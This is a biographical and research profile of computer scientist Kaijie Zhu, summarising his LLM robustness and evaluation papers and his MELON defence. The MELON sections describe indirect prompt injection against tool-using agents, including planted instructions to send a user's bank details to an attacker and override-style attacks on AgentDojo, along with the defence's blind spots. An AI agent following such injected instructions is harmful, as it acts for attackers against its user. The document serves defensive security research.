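# Kaijie Zhu: career and research from Microsoft Research Asia to UC Santa Barbara

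## Education, posts and collaborators, 2017 to 2026

Kaijie Zhu is a computer scientist who has been a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) since September 2024. He studies how to test large language models, how easily small changes to their input cause errors and, more recently, how to train and protect agents built from them. His first papers on these models date from an internship at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. He has since interned at Microsoft Research in Redmond and at the chipmaker AMD.

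A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text in reply to a prompt. An agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as email or a command line, that carries out a task in several steps. Each request the agent makes to run a tool with given arguments is a tool call. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending agents, gives the example of a user who wants a summary of an agenda and the time of the next event. The agent makes a tool call to retrieve the events for a date and reads the result. It then chooses its next step based on the user's request, its own earlier actions and everything the tools have returned so far.

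Much of Zhu's work concerns adversarial prompts and indirect prompt injection, two ways in which LLMs and the agents built on them go wrong. Someone creates an adversarial prompt by making small changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as typos or synonyms, to test whether a model still answers correctly. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in data the agent will retrieve, such as a website, email or file, instead of changing the user's prompt. The aim is to make the agent act for the attacker and not the user. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the LLM's inputs or outputs and can only plant text where the agent will find it. In their example, the text orders the agent to send the user's bank account and password to a hacker's address.

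A model confused by a typo gives its user a worse answer, while an agent that follows an injected instruction carries out someone else's task, and may do it well. Injection is also hard to filter out. The planted task can be ordinary and legitimate, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so a check for harmful requests may not flag it.

### From Wuhan to Santa Barbara

According to his February 2026 CV, Zhu earned a bachelor's degree from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, where he was in the computer science programme's "ACM Class" from September 2017 to June 2021. He then studied for a master's in computer science at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing from September 2021 to June 2024. At least two earlier CVs he put online agree about his schooling.

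Zhu interned at Microsoft Research Asia during his master's, but the starting date is uncertain. The oldest CV, which appears to date from late 2023, lists a start of October 2022. The next, from early 2025, lists the internship as March 2023 to April 2024, and Zhu kept those dates in 2026.

Each starting date coincides with the start of a project. In the oldest CV, Zhu dates *robustlearn*, a collection of research on robust machine learning, from October 2022, and *promptbench*, his software for evaluating LLMs, from March 2023. Perhaps the earlier date marks the first joint work and the later one the formal appointment, but Zhu doesn't explain the change in any of the CVs. According to an earlier version of his homepage, the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) accepted his first paper with the group on 18 July 2023. Four months would be a short time to do the research, write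 it up and get it through review, which suggests some collaboration before March.

That paper introduced RiFT, a method for fine-tuning adversarially trained models (models trained on deliberately distorted inputs) so that they also do better on ordinary data. Zhu's advisers at the laboratory were Jindong Wang and Xing Xie, and he soon turned to LLMs under their supervision. He tested models with adversarial prompts in PromptRobust, and in DyVal and DyVal 2 he generated new questions so that a model could not score well just because the questions were in its training data. He also led work on the PromptBench software library and contributed to a large survey of LLM evaluation.

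Zhu began a doctorate at UCSB in September 2024 under William Wang and Wenbo Guo. In early 2025 Zhu expected to finish in June 2029, but by February 2026 the expected date had moved up to June 2028.

In his oldest CV, Zhu listed his research interests as adversarial robustness, the detection of AI-generated content and the evaluation of LLMs. By early 2025 he had dropped detection and added indirect prompt injection and agents. A year later he listed only agents that use tools, and divided this interest into evaluating them, improving them by training and securing them against injection.

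Zhu did two industrial internships during his doctorate. From June to September 2025 he was at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, advised by Sheng Zhang and Hoifung Poon. He worked on process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of an LLM's reasoning as well as the final answer. The labels used to train such models are often wrong, and Zhu describes his contribution as a new method of synthesising data and a ranking loss (a training objective based on putting candidates in order) to limit the harm from these errors. Neither Zhang nor Poon co-authored any of his main papers. Zhu returned to the subject with a different team in *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning process rewards from examples of expert reasoning.

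The part-time internship at AMD in Santa Clara, California, began in October 2025, with Jialian Wu as adviser. Zhu's February 2026 CV lists March 2026 as the end date, which was then still planned. The internship led to *TermiGen* (Zhu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that generates practice tasks for agents that work at a command line. Five of the paper's thirteen authors list AMD as their affiliation.

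The AMD post is the last that Zhu lists. Information about him after March 2026 comes only from conference proceedings, which list three of his papers for meetings later that year.

### Supervisors and co-authors

Zhu's most frequent co-author is Jindong Wang, who worked on thirteen of his seventeen main papers. This count leaves out papers by several namesakes, which dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists on the same *Kaijie Zhu* author page. One of the namesakes is a supply chain specialist whose articles go back to 2004.

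Wang was a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Asia from 2019 to 2024 and has been an assistant professor at William & Mary since January 2025, according to the recruiting notice *Prof Jindong Wang is recruiting fully funded PhD students Fall 2026*. His field there is data science, and the university's page *Jindong Wang* lists machine learning, LLMs and AI for the social sciences among his interests. Xing Xie, the other adviser in Beijing, co-wrote nine of the seventeen papers. The last of the nine was DyVal 2, which the team posted in February 2024, two months before Zhu's internship ended.

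Zhu continued to work with Wang. *MELON*, from February 2025, is the only one of the main papers that lists Wang together with Zhu's Santa Barbara advisers, and it gives Wang's affiliation as William & Mary. Zhu and Wang also co-wrote an eight-author study of synthetic training data that month. Miaomiao Li, Hao Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, trained LLMs on mixtures of real text and text written by other LLMs, varying the share of biased material. The models inherited the bias and did worse on tasks directly related to it, and the three remedies the team tried varied in effectiveness from task to task. The study concentrates on gender and cultural bias, so it does not settle whether models inherit other kinds, such as racial bias, in the same way. It was presented at the 2026 meeting of the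 Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), as an oral presentation according to co-author Weijia Zhang.

In Beijing, Zhu also worked on several projects led by other people, which were closer to social science than his own. In EmotionPrompt, Cheng Li and colleagues tried to improve LLMs' results by adding emotional appeals to the prompt. CompeteAI, by Qinlin Zhao and colleagues, studied how LLM agents behave when they compete. In AgentReview, Yiqiao Jin and colleagues simulated scientific peer review with LLM agents and attributed a 37.1% variation in decisions on papers to the reviewers' biases. Yixuan Zhang, who was a researcher at William & Mary well before Wang arrived there, co-wrote EmotionPrompt and CompeteAI. Zhao also worked with Zhu on DyVal 2 and the PromptBench library.

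Zhu listed the senior researchers Neil Zhenqiang Gong of Duke University and Diyi Yang of Stanford University as collaborators. Both co-wrote DyVal, and Gong had already worked on PromptRobust.

Wenyue Hua collaborated with Zhu on both the Beijing work and the later work on agents. Hua led *Disentangling Logic*, with Zhu as second author. The paper tests whether LLMs solve a logic problem equally well in abstract symbols and in a story from everyday life or some field of knowledge. Both also worked on NPHardEval4V, a reasoning benchmark for models that handle images as well as text. Hua, Zhu and William Wang all co-authored *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, March 2025), which tests whether agents follow an organisation's operating procedures.

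Of the two advisers at Santa Barbara, Guo has the closer tie to security. He is an assistant professor of computer science who lists the security and safety of agents among his current research topics. He earned his doctorate at Penn State and then worked under Dawn Song at UC Berkeley. He co-wrote *MELON* and all three papers that Zhu and his colleagues posted in January and February 2026. The first of these, *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on building, monitoring and repairing software, and Song is one of its seventeen authors. William Wang co-wrote *MELON*, *DevOps-Gym* and *TermiGen*.

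Zhu's coauthors on the 2026 papers work for a wider range of employers than his coauthors on any paper from his first months at Santa Barbara. Lun Wang, of Google and later Google DeepMind, coauthored all three papers. Xian Wu, who shares first authorship of *rePIRL* with Zhu, works at Meta AI. Yuheng Tang, who shares first authorship of *DevOps-Gym*, and Yuzhou Nie, second author of *TermiGen*, are both at UCSB.

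Microsoft gave Zhu its Star of Tomorrow award in 2024. In January 2025, the organisers of the Rising Stars in AI Symposium at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, selected him to give a talk. That February, he hosted a tutorial on evaluating LLMs at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference with Jindong Wang, Linyi Yang, Yue Feng and Yue Zhang. He also lists a 2025 tutorial at the computer vision conference CVPR on evaluating models that combine text with other media.

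### The main papers and where they appeared

Zhu's own publication lists are a good record of what he has written but are less reliable about where it was published. In the clearest case, he lists a paper called AgentOrca at ACL 2025. His author page in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's proceedings, doesn't include AgentOrca. It lists SOPBench, published in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), with the same authors plus Chi Wang. The two are certainly the same work, since the method chapter of *SOPBench* is still titled "AgentOrca Evaluation Framework".

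EMNLP 2026 had not yet taken place when Zhu wrote the February CV, so its absence there is expected. The ACL 2025 label is odd, because the ACL Anthology lists only one 2025 paper by Zhu, *Disentangling Logic*, in the ACL's companion Findings volume. That paper is missing from the CV and, like SOPBench, has Hua as an author. A mix-up between the two papers or a workshop that published no proceedings would explain the label equally well.

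The publication record for the work on emotion is similarly confusing. Early in 2025 Zhu listed EmotionPrompt under the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). For that conference, dblp instead lists *The Good, The Bad, and Why: Unveiling Emotions in Generative AI*, which has all seven EmotionPrompt authors plus others. Neither title appears in the 2026 CV.

Some of the remaining differences arose as papers moved from submission to publication. Zhu submitted *MELON* to ICML 2025 under the name COCO. The February 2026 CV lists *rePIRL* as a submission with four authors, including William Wang. The version in the ICML 2026 proceedings has five, with Ying Zhang and Lun Wang added and William Wang removed. Zhu was the fifth author on the preprint of the survey of LLM evaluation and the sixth on the journal version.

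Zhu has used the name PromptBench for two papers. The first, from June 2023, is the study of adversarial prompts that he later renamed PromptRobust. The second, from December 2023, describes the software library and is still called PromptBench.

Zhu is first or joint first author of nine of the seventeen papers. The other venues are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* (TIST), and LAMPS, a workshop at the computer security conference CCS.

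| First posted | Title | Venue | Zhu's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *PromptRobust* (at first *PromptBench*) | LAMPS workshop, CCS 2024 | First of 11 |
| July 2023 | *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* | TIST, 2024 | Sixth of 16 |
| July 2023 | *EmotionPrompt* | Preprint | Third of 7 |
| August 2023 | *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (RiFT) | ICCV 2023 | First of 5 |
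| September 2023 | *DyVal* | ICLR 2024 | Joint first of 6 |
| October 2023 | *CompeteAI* | ICML 2024 | Fifth of 7 |
| December 2023 | *PromptBench: A Unified Library for Evaluation of Large Language Models* | JMLR, 2024 | First of 5 |
| December 2023 | *The Good, The Bad, and Why* | ICML 2024 | Fourth of 10 |
| February 2024 | *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (DyVal 2) | ICML 2024 | First of 5 |
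| June 2024 | *Disentangling Logic* | Findings of ACL 2025 | Second of 10 |
| June 2024 | *AgentReview* | EMNLP 2024 | Fifth of 7 |
| February 2025 | *MELON* | ICML 2025 | First of 5 |
| February 2025 | *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance* | ACL 2026 | Sixth of 8 |
| March 2025 | *SOPBench* (also *AgentOrca*) | EMNLP 2026 | Seventh of 11 |
| January 2026 | *DevOps-Gym* | ICLR 2026 | Joint first of 17 |
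| February 2026 | *rePIRL* | ICML 2026 | Joint first of 5 |
| February 2026 | *TermiGen* | Preprint, submitted to ICML 2026 | First of 13 |

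## Robustness and evaluation research at Microsoft Research Asia

In Beijing, Zhu mostly studied how much a model's test score depends on the exact inputs in the test. He began with image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. The usual defence, adversarial training on images with such noise, makes a classifier harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network called WideResNet34-10 correctly labels about 95% of the test images after normal training and about 87% after adversarial training.

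### RiFT: retraining one layer of an image classifier

In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried to recover some of this lost accuracy without repeating the adversarial training. Zhu listed only Chinese Academy of Sciences affiliations on the paper. The paper's method, RiFT, relies on some layers contributing very little to the network's resistance to noise. Retraining such a layer on ordinary images should therefore do little harm to that resistance.

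To find it, the team measured how much harm a small change to each layer could do. They called this the layer's module robust criticality (MRC):

MRC(i) = max R(θ + Δ) − R(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights, and R is its robust loss, its error on the most damaging altered versions of the images. The change Δ affects only layer i and is at most a tenth the size of that layer's weights. Searching for the worst images and the worst weights together would be slow, so the team generated the altered images once and then searched only over the weights.

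Layers differed widely in how much changing them reduced accuracy. In ResNet18, a smaller network, the worst change to one layer lowered accuracy on altered CIFAR10 images by 2.86 percentage points, while the worst change to another lowered it by 53.03 points, nearly all the accuracy the network had.

The team then froze every layer except the least critical one and trained that layer on ordinary images. Finally, they blended the old weights with the new:

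blended weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights

They chose the blend with the highest accuracy on ordinary images among those that lost no more than 0.1 points of robustness. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Across three networks and three image datasets, RiFT raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 points on ordinary images and by 0.6 to 2.2 points on images with defects such as blur or fog. Accuracy on adversarial images barely changed. Preserving this robustness depended on which layer was retrained. Retraining all of ResNet18 gave about the same accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 images (83.56%, against 83.44% for RiFT) but reduced adversarial robustness by about a point.

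These gains are modest compared with the loss they are meant to repair. On CIFAR10, WideResNet34-10 recovered about half a point of the nearly eight it had lost. Zhu and colleagues also used test accuracy to decide which weights to keep, which probably inflates the results a little.

### PromptRobust: small changes to the prompt

Zhu had already moved on to LLMs by the time RiFT appeared in August 2023. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) first posted *PromptRobust*, then called PromptBench, on 7 June 2023. They altered the instructions given to a model but not the data. Users often apply one instruction to many items, such as a thousand film reviews, so a bad instruction can spoil every answer.

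They made changes at four levels. Most of the examples below start from an instruction to calculate the answer to a problem "as a mathematics instructor". The drops are averages over all the models and datasets in the October 2023 revision, *PromptBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Where two figures appear, the team used two algorithms.

| Level | Change | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
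| Character | Typos | "answer" becomes "answex" | 17% and 21% |
| Word | Synonyms or words that fit the context | "answer" becomes "sum" | 31% and 33% |
| Sentence | Irrelevant text at the end | "and false is not true" | 11% and 12% |
| Meaning | A differently worded prompt, translated into English from one of six languages | "Compute the result of" the problem | 22% |

The measure is the performance drop rate (PDR), the share of its original score that a model loses:

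PDR = 1 − (score with the altered prompt ÷ score with the original prompt)

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the original prompt and 60 with the altered one, its PDR is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. A model that falls from 40 correct answers to 20 also loses 20, but its PDR is 50%. A negative PDR means the model did better with the altered prompt.

Word changes did the most damage. The most effective word-level algorithm caused an average drop of 33% according to the results, although the introduction to the same revision gives 39%. For typos and synonyms, the algorithm removed each word in turn to find which ones mattered most to the model's accuracy, then looked for the replacements that did the most harm. At the other two levels, the team kept the most damaging candidate. The PDR is therefore closer to a worst case than to an average user's experience.

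The benchmark covers eight tasks, including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics, and 13 datasets. For each dataset and each of five models, the team attacked 12 prompts with seven algorithms. That would make 5,460 adversarial prompts, but the total is 4,788 because it excludes Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B-chat on four datasets where they gave meaningless output.

Vicuna lost 69% of its score on average, Llama 2 51%, ChatGPT 18%, Flan-T5-large 13% and UL2 8%. Size doesn't explain this ranking, since Flan-T5-large has only 0.8 billion parameters and did better than ChatGPT. GPT-4 also lost 8%, but its figure isn't comparable because the team reused the prompts they had optimised against ChatGPT. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, but it might well have found more damaging prompts.

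Adding three worked examples to a prompt reduced the average drop from about a third to 21%. This is probably the most useful finding for prompt writers, because they can apply it without access to the model's internals.

A synonym attack is a fair test only if the altered prompt keeps its meaning. Five volunteers compared original and altered prompts and judged at least 85% of the alterations acceptable. The rest can distort the meaning badly, as in one of the team's own illustrations, where an algorithm changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address". Zhu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the meaningless prompts and reached the same conclusions.

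### DyVal: new questions from a graph

Test questions that end up in a model's training data inflate its score. This data contamination is hard to rule out when developers train on much of the public internet, where the benchmarks are also published. Zhu addressed the problem with dynamic evaluation, which tests models on newly generated questions.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, posted in September 2023, generated the questions from directed acyclic graphs. Such a graph consists of points, called nodes, joined by one-way links that never form a loop. In an arithmetic problem, each node holds either a starting number or an operation on other nodes. One of the team's examples, with the names shortened to letters, works like this:

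- A is 9, B is 3 and D is 4.
- C is the sum of A and B, which makes 12.
- E is the square root of D, which makes 2.
- F is C minus E, which makes 10.

The program picks the numbers and operations at random and computes the answer as it builds the graph. It then describes each node in a plain sentence ("The value of A is 9") and adds a question about the value of F. Nobody has to write or mark the question by hand. To make the question harder, the team can add levels, branches or links to the graph, or include irrelevant descriptions.

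At the hardest of the four difficulty levels, an arithmetic graph has seven operations and eight starting numbers. With six possible operations and ten possible numbers, there are 6⁷ × 10⁸ possible graphs, or about 28 trillion, so a repeated question is very unlikely. The easiest level has one operation and two numbers, which allows only 600 graphs. A test of 500 such questions will contain many repeats, though a model that has memorised simple sums has arguably learned the skill being tested.

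The team used the method to test models on seven tasks in arithmetic, linear equations, logic and finding paths through a network. GPT-4 did best. Its arithmetic score fell from about 99% at the easiest level to about 79% at the hardest, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from about 97% to 72%. GPT-4's score on linear equations fell from about 57% to 37%, but it stayed close to 100% on simple true-or-false logic at every level.

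Zhu and colleagues also gave the mathematics and logic problems at the hardest level to 82 people with at least a bachelor's degree. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the human average on most tasks.

The order of the sentences describing a graph also affected GPT-4's accuracy. On the hardest questions about whether one node could be reached from another, it scored 63% with the sentences in one order and 77% with them reversed, even though the graphs and correct answers were the same.

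Four of the eight models scored zero or almost zero on every task: Flan-T5-large, phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B. The last three had excellent results on existing benchmarks, and the team suspected data contamination or poor training data. But some of the tasks have only two possible answers, so even random guessing should get about half of those questions right. The prompts also required the answer to be placed between triple angle brackets. A model that did not follow this format would score zero or almost zero, regardless of its ability in logic or arithmetic.

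It seems likely that formatting explains at least part of the failure, which makes the zeros weak evidence of contamination.

The team also trained Llama2-13B-chat on DyVal questions, and the model improved on six existing benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This result supports using DyVal as a source of training data, but it also shows a limit of dynamic evaluation. Anyone with the generator can train a model on the same type of question, even though new questions prevent training on the answers themselves.

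### DyVal 2: existing questions in new words

DyVal generates questions from graphs, so it works only for tasks with a clear structure and can't produce history questions, for example. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses LLMs to rewrite questions from existing benchmarks. One LLM rewrites the question and a second compares it with the original. If the second rejects the rewrite, the first tries again. The team used GPT-4-Turbo in both roles.

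They made five kinds of change: rewording the question, rewording the answer choices, shuffling the choices, adding irrelevant context and adding a wrong fifth choice. In one original question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the task is to work out that she earns $18 a day. The new version has the same numbers and answer, but in a much longer story about her farm and her breakfast.

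Every model did worse on the rewritten questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the rewriting. MMLU covers 57 subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and BBH here means three reasoning tasks from a larger collection. For GSM8K and BBH, the only changes were the rewording and the extra context.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.4 → 68.9 | 96.2 → 84.7 | 95.2 → 88.5 | 88.5 → 87.8 |
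| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.1 → 56.2 | 85.4 → 74.6 | 77.7 → 71.5 | 54.7 → 49.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 67.0 → 55.6 | 86.2 → 75.9 | 23.0 → 20.4 | 65.5 → 60.0 |
| Yi-34B | 67.3 → 63.3 | 86.8 → 74.0 | 73.5 → 68.5 | 55.5 → 52.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 66.5 → 55.2 | 84.5 → 70.4 | 61.6 → 47.2 | 53.5 → 40.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.9 → 49.7 | 73.6 → 64.2 | 52.9 → 51.5 | 38.5 → 38.2 |

Zhu and colleagues interpreted the drops as a sign of contamination and concluded that GPT-4-Turbo was the most contaminated. The second claim looks doubtful. GPT-4-Turbo lost the most points on MMLU, but it also started with the highest score. Its performance drop rate, a metric from PromptRobust that measures the loss as a share of the original score, was 18%, about the same as for GPT-3.5-Turbo (18%), Gemini Pro (17%) and Mixtral (17%).

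The drops may also have a cause other than memorisation, because some of the changes make a question harder. A fifth choice lowers the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 20%, and irrelevant context gives the model more to sort through. To check this, the team collected 30 new reasoning questions that no model could have seen, and GPT-4 scored 60% on both the originals and the rewritten versions. That supports the contamination explanation, but 30 questions is a small sample, and they tested reasoning, whereas MMLU, where GPT-4-Turbo's score fell furthest, largely tests knowledge.

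Thirty people reviewed 1,800 of the rewritten questions, drawn from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, to check whether they still tested the same skill. They judged 94% equivalent to the original and found that the recorded answer was still correct in 97%. If 3% of the recorded answers are wrong, that could explain about three of the 15.5 points that GPT-4-Turbo lost on MMLU. The share of wrong answers may be higher in the main test, because it combined all five changes, while the reviewers saw questions with changes aimed at one ability at a time.

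One of the team's published examples shows how a rewritten question can pass the check and still test a different skill. The original quotes a sentence by the historian Edward Gibbon about religion in the Roman world and asks for a summary of his view, while the new version leaves out the quotation. A student could answer the original by reading carefully, but would need to know something about Gibbon to answer the new version. The team told GPT-4-Turbo, which acted as judge, to check that both versions tested the same "concept or knowledge area", which is a looser standard than testing the same skill.

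Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting changed the meaning of some questions. The problem was worse when they used GPT-3.5-Turbo or Gemini Pro for the rewriting, and GPT-4-Turbo didn't reliably catch the errors.

The study, which is more recent than PromptRobust, also measured sensitivity to wording. Rewording the questions, with no other change, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's MMLU score from 84.4% to 78.4%. Neither study covers the models of 2025 and 2026, so their percentages don't show how sensitive current models are. Researchers have continued to build on the approach. *ThinkBench* (2025), a dynamic test of reasoning on unfamiliar kinds of question, cites PromptRobust and both DyVal papers.

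### The survey and the PromptBench library

Zhu co-wrote the much-cited *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which sorts the research by what to test, where to test it and how.

The PromptBench library put much of the Beijing work into one package. The team released the first version on 5 December 2023, and Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) described it in *PromptBench*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Researchers can use it to load a model and a dataset, try different ways of writing the prompt and compare the scores. Microsoft's guide to the software, *PromptBench* (2023), lists the seven attack algorithms from PromptRobust, the DyVal question generator and EmotionPrompt among its features. In March 2024 the team added models that handle images as well as text. The latest update in the guide, from 26 May 2024, added support for GPT-4o.

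The library attracted a fair amount of interest on GitHub, a code-hosting site where users bookmark projects by starring them. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed 2,606 stars in May 2025, when the project was still open to changes. By 18 June 2026 it had 2,808, according to OpenTrain's *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, a web page that compares software for testing models with many prompts.

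The project is no longer maintained. The 2024 article promised continuous support, but the code last changed on 20 February 2026, and Microsoft has since moved the project to its archive of read-only software. Anyone can still copy the code and develop it further.

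## MELON, a defence against instructions hidden in an agent's data

*MELON*, short for "Masked re-Execution and TooL comparisON", is Zhu's main security paper. It tests whether an injection has taken over an agent by replacing the user's request and checking whether the agent's next action stays the same when it should have changed. This is almost the reverse of the test in PromptRobust, where Zhu altered the instructions to a model and checked whether its answer changed when it should have stayed the same.

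Zhu and colleagues based MELON on the observation that a hijacked agent's next step hardly depends on the user's request, because the agent is following instructions injected into the data it has read. If the request were different, a normal agent would act differently, but a hijacked one would carry on with the attacker's task.

### Two runs of the same task

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file about a team lunch. Someone else has added a line to the file telling the reader to email the menu to pat@example.com. MELON works like this:

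1. In the normal run, the agent reads the file and the LLM proposes its next action. Say it falls for the added line and proposes an email to Pat. MELON holds this tool call back while it checks it.
2. In the masked run, the same LLM gets everything the tools have returned so far, but with a neutral request in place of the user's. The neutral request is to summarise the contents of a file and to follow any instructions in them first. The LLM again proposes an email to Pat.
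3. MELON adds the tool calls from the masked run to a store, which it keeps for later steps.
4. MELON compares each tool call from the normal run with every call in the store. The two emails match, so it stops the agent before the message goes out.

If the agent had ignored the added line, the normal run would have produced a summary and no email. The masked run would still have put an email in the store, but nothing in the normal run would have matched it, so the user would have received the summary. Zhu and colleagues compare the two runs instead of raising an alarm whenever the masked run produces a tool call, because many injections fail and the simpler rule would interrupt agents that were working correctly.

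The two emails may have different subject lines, so an exact comparison could miss the match. MELON first shortens each call to the arguments that matter for security. For an email it keeps only the recipients, and for a payment the recipient and the amount. An OpenAI embedding model then turns each shortened call into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. MELON measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, their cosine similarity:

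sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|)

Here c is a call from the normal run, h is a call in the store and φ turns a call into its vector. Identical calls score 1, and MELON raises an alarm at any score above 0.8.

### What each part contributes

Zhu and colleagues removed one design choice at a time and repeated the test with GPT-4o, using the attack that worked best against it.

| Version | Tasks completed without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
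|---|---|---|---|
| Full MELON | 68.04% | 32.91% | 0.95% |
| User's request deleted, with no neutral request | 69.07% | 32.43% | 2.70% |
| No store of earlier calls | 67.01% | 29.41% | 1.75% |
| Whole replies compared, not just tool calls | 78.35% | 39.27% | 17.33% |

The most important design choice is to compare only tool calls. An LLM's reply also contains text, which differs between the runs even when both send the same email. In the lunch example, the normal run might discuss the menu while the masked run describes the file. A version that compared whole replies missed attacks because of these differences, and 109 of the 629 attacks succeeded, compared with six under the full method. Its utility was higher, presumably because it raised fewer alarms of any kind.

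The neutral request gives the LLM a task in the masked run. Without it, the LLM sees a series of earlier tool calls and may just continue the pattern instead of looking for instructions. The store handles cases where the two runs propose the same call at different steps. The masked run has no user task to finish and may propose the email to Pat at once, while the normal run might finish something for the user first and send the email a step later. Removing the neutral request let through 11 more attacks and removing the store let through five more, so the evidence for these two choices is weaker.

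MELON isn't very sensitive to its settings, at least on this test. Replacing the neutral request with a translation, grammar or sentiment task kept attack success between 0.95% and 1.43%. Thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 kept it between 0.95% and 1.11%. But in the setup instructions for their public code, Zhu and colleagues set the threshold to 0.1, far below any threshold in the paper, and give no reason. Copying that example would probably produce a detector that stops more runs than the one in the paper.

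### Results on AgentDojo

The team tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates agents for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, each of which combines a user task with an attacker's task. Because the tools act on a simulated environment, a program can check afterwards what the agent did.

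Zhu and colleagues used four attacks, which present the attacker's task as a to-do note, an order to ignore earlier instructions, a system message or an important personal message from the user. They compared MELON with five other defences on three models. MELON-Aug is MELON combined with one of those five, the repeated prompt. These are the results for GPT-4o, with the last two columns averaged over the four attacks:

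| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80.41% | 69.08% | 16.06% |
| Delimiting | Marks where retrieved text begins and ends | 82.47% | 69.75% | 13.39% |
| Repeat prompt | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 83.51% | 77.86% | 9.18% |
| Tool filter | Lets the LLM choose the necessary tools in advance and removes the rest | 65.98% | 65.54% | 2.34% |
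| DeBERTa detector | Uses a small trained classifier to look for injections | 38.14% | 21.34% | 2.58% |
| LLM detector | Asks GPT-4o whether the data contains an injection | 81.44% | 20.83% | 1.27% |
| MELON | Compares the normal and masked runs | 68.04% | 58.78% | 0.24% |
| MELON-Aug | Adds the repeated prompt to MELON | 76.29% | 68.72% | 0.32% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that MELON outperforms the best existing defences in both preventing attacks and preserving utility. On GPT-4o, MELON on its own was better at preventing attacks, but delimiting, the repeated prompt and the tool filter all left the agent with higher utility under attack. The conclusion fits MELON-Aug better, since it beat the tool filter on both measures and completed almost as many tasks under attack as an agent with no defence.

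Success rates also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. When GPT-4o had no defence, three of the four attacks succeeded in less than 6% of cases, but the personal message succeeded in 51.03%. With MELON, the personal message succeeded in only six cases (0.95%) instead of 321, but utility under attack fell from 54.05% to 32.91%.

Much of this loss occurs because MELON ends the whole run when it raises an alarm, which usually leaves the user's task unfinished. It is less clear whether this should count as a loss. Under the paper's definition, a case counts towards utility under attack only if the agent completes the user's task and avoids the attacker's. No case could then count towards both utility and attack success, yet the two figures for undefended GPT-4o add up to 105%. The utility figure must therefore include at least 32 cases in which the agent completed both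 tasks. Stopping such a run lowers MELON's utility score, although most users would surely want the run stopped.

AgentDojo's design makes some tasks impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text overwrites the information needed to pay it. No defence can recover the missing information, so such cases lower every defence's utility under attack.

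On the other two models, MELON again stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered utility. Average attack success fell from 15.78% to 0.95% on o3-mini and from 28.50% to 1.27% on Llama-3.3-70B, while utility under attack fell by about ten points on o3-mini and eight on Llama. Adding the repeated prompt recovered most of the lost utility on Llama but only one point on o3-mini.

The columns for individual attacks on Llama may be in the wrong order. With no defence, the to-do note succeeded in 63.43% of cases and the personal message in 6.20%. This is the opposite of the pattern on GPT-4o, and Zhu and colleagues describe the personal message as the most successful attack. Such an error would not affect the averages.

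MELON checks only tool calls, so it misses attacks that do their harm through the text of the agent's reply.

### False alarms and the cost of a second run

When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 78 of the 97 user tasks without a defence, 66 with MELON and 74 with MELON-Aug. MELON raised nine false alarms, a rate of 9.28%, although the breakdown by agent in the paper's appendix adds up to eight. The DeBERTa detector's false alarm rate was 61.86%, and the LLM detector raised none.

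According to Zhu and colleagues, all nine false alarms came from requests to carry out instructions from an outside source without checking them. In one, Alice asks the agent to do everything on her to-do list, which is on a website. The agent follows the list in the normal run because Alice asked it to, and in the masked run because the neutral request allows any instructions. The tool calls match, so MELON stops the agent. Another false alarm came from a request to pay a bill that gave the account number and asked for a transfer.

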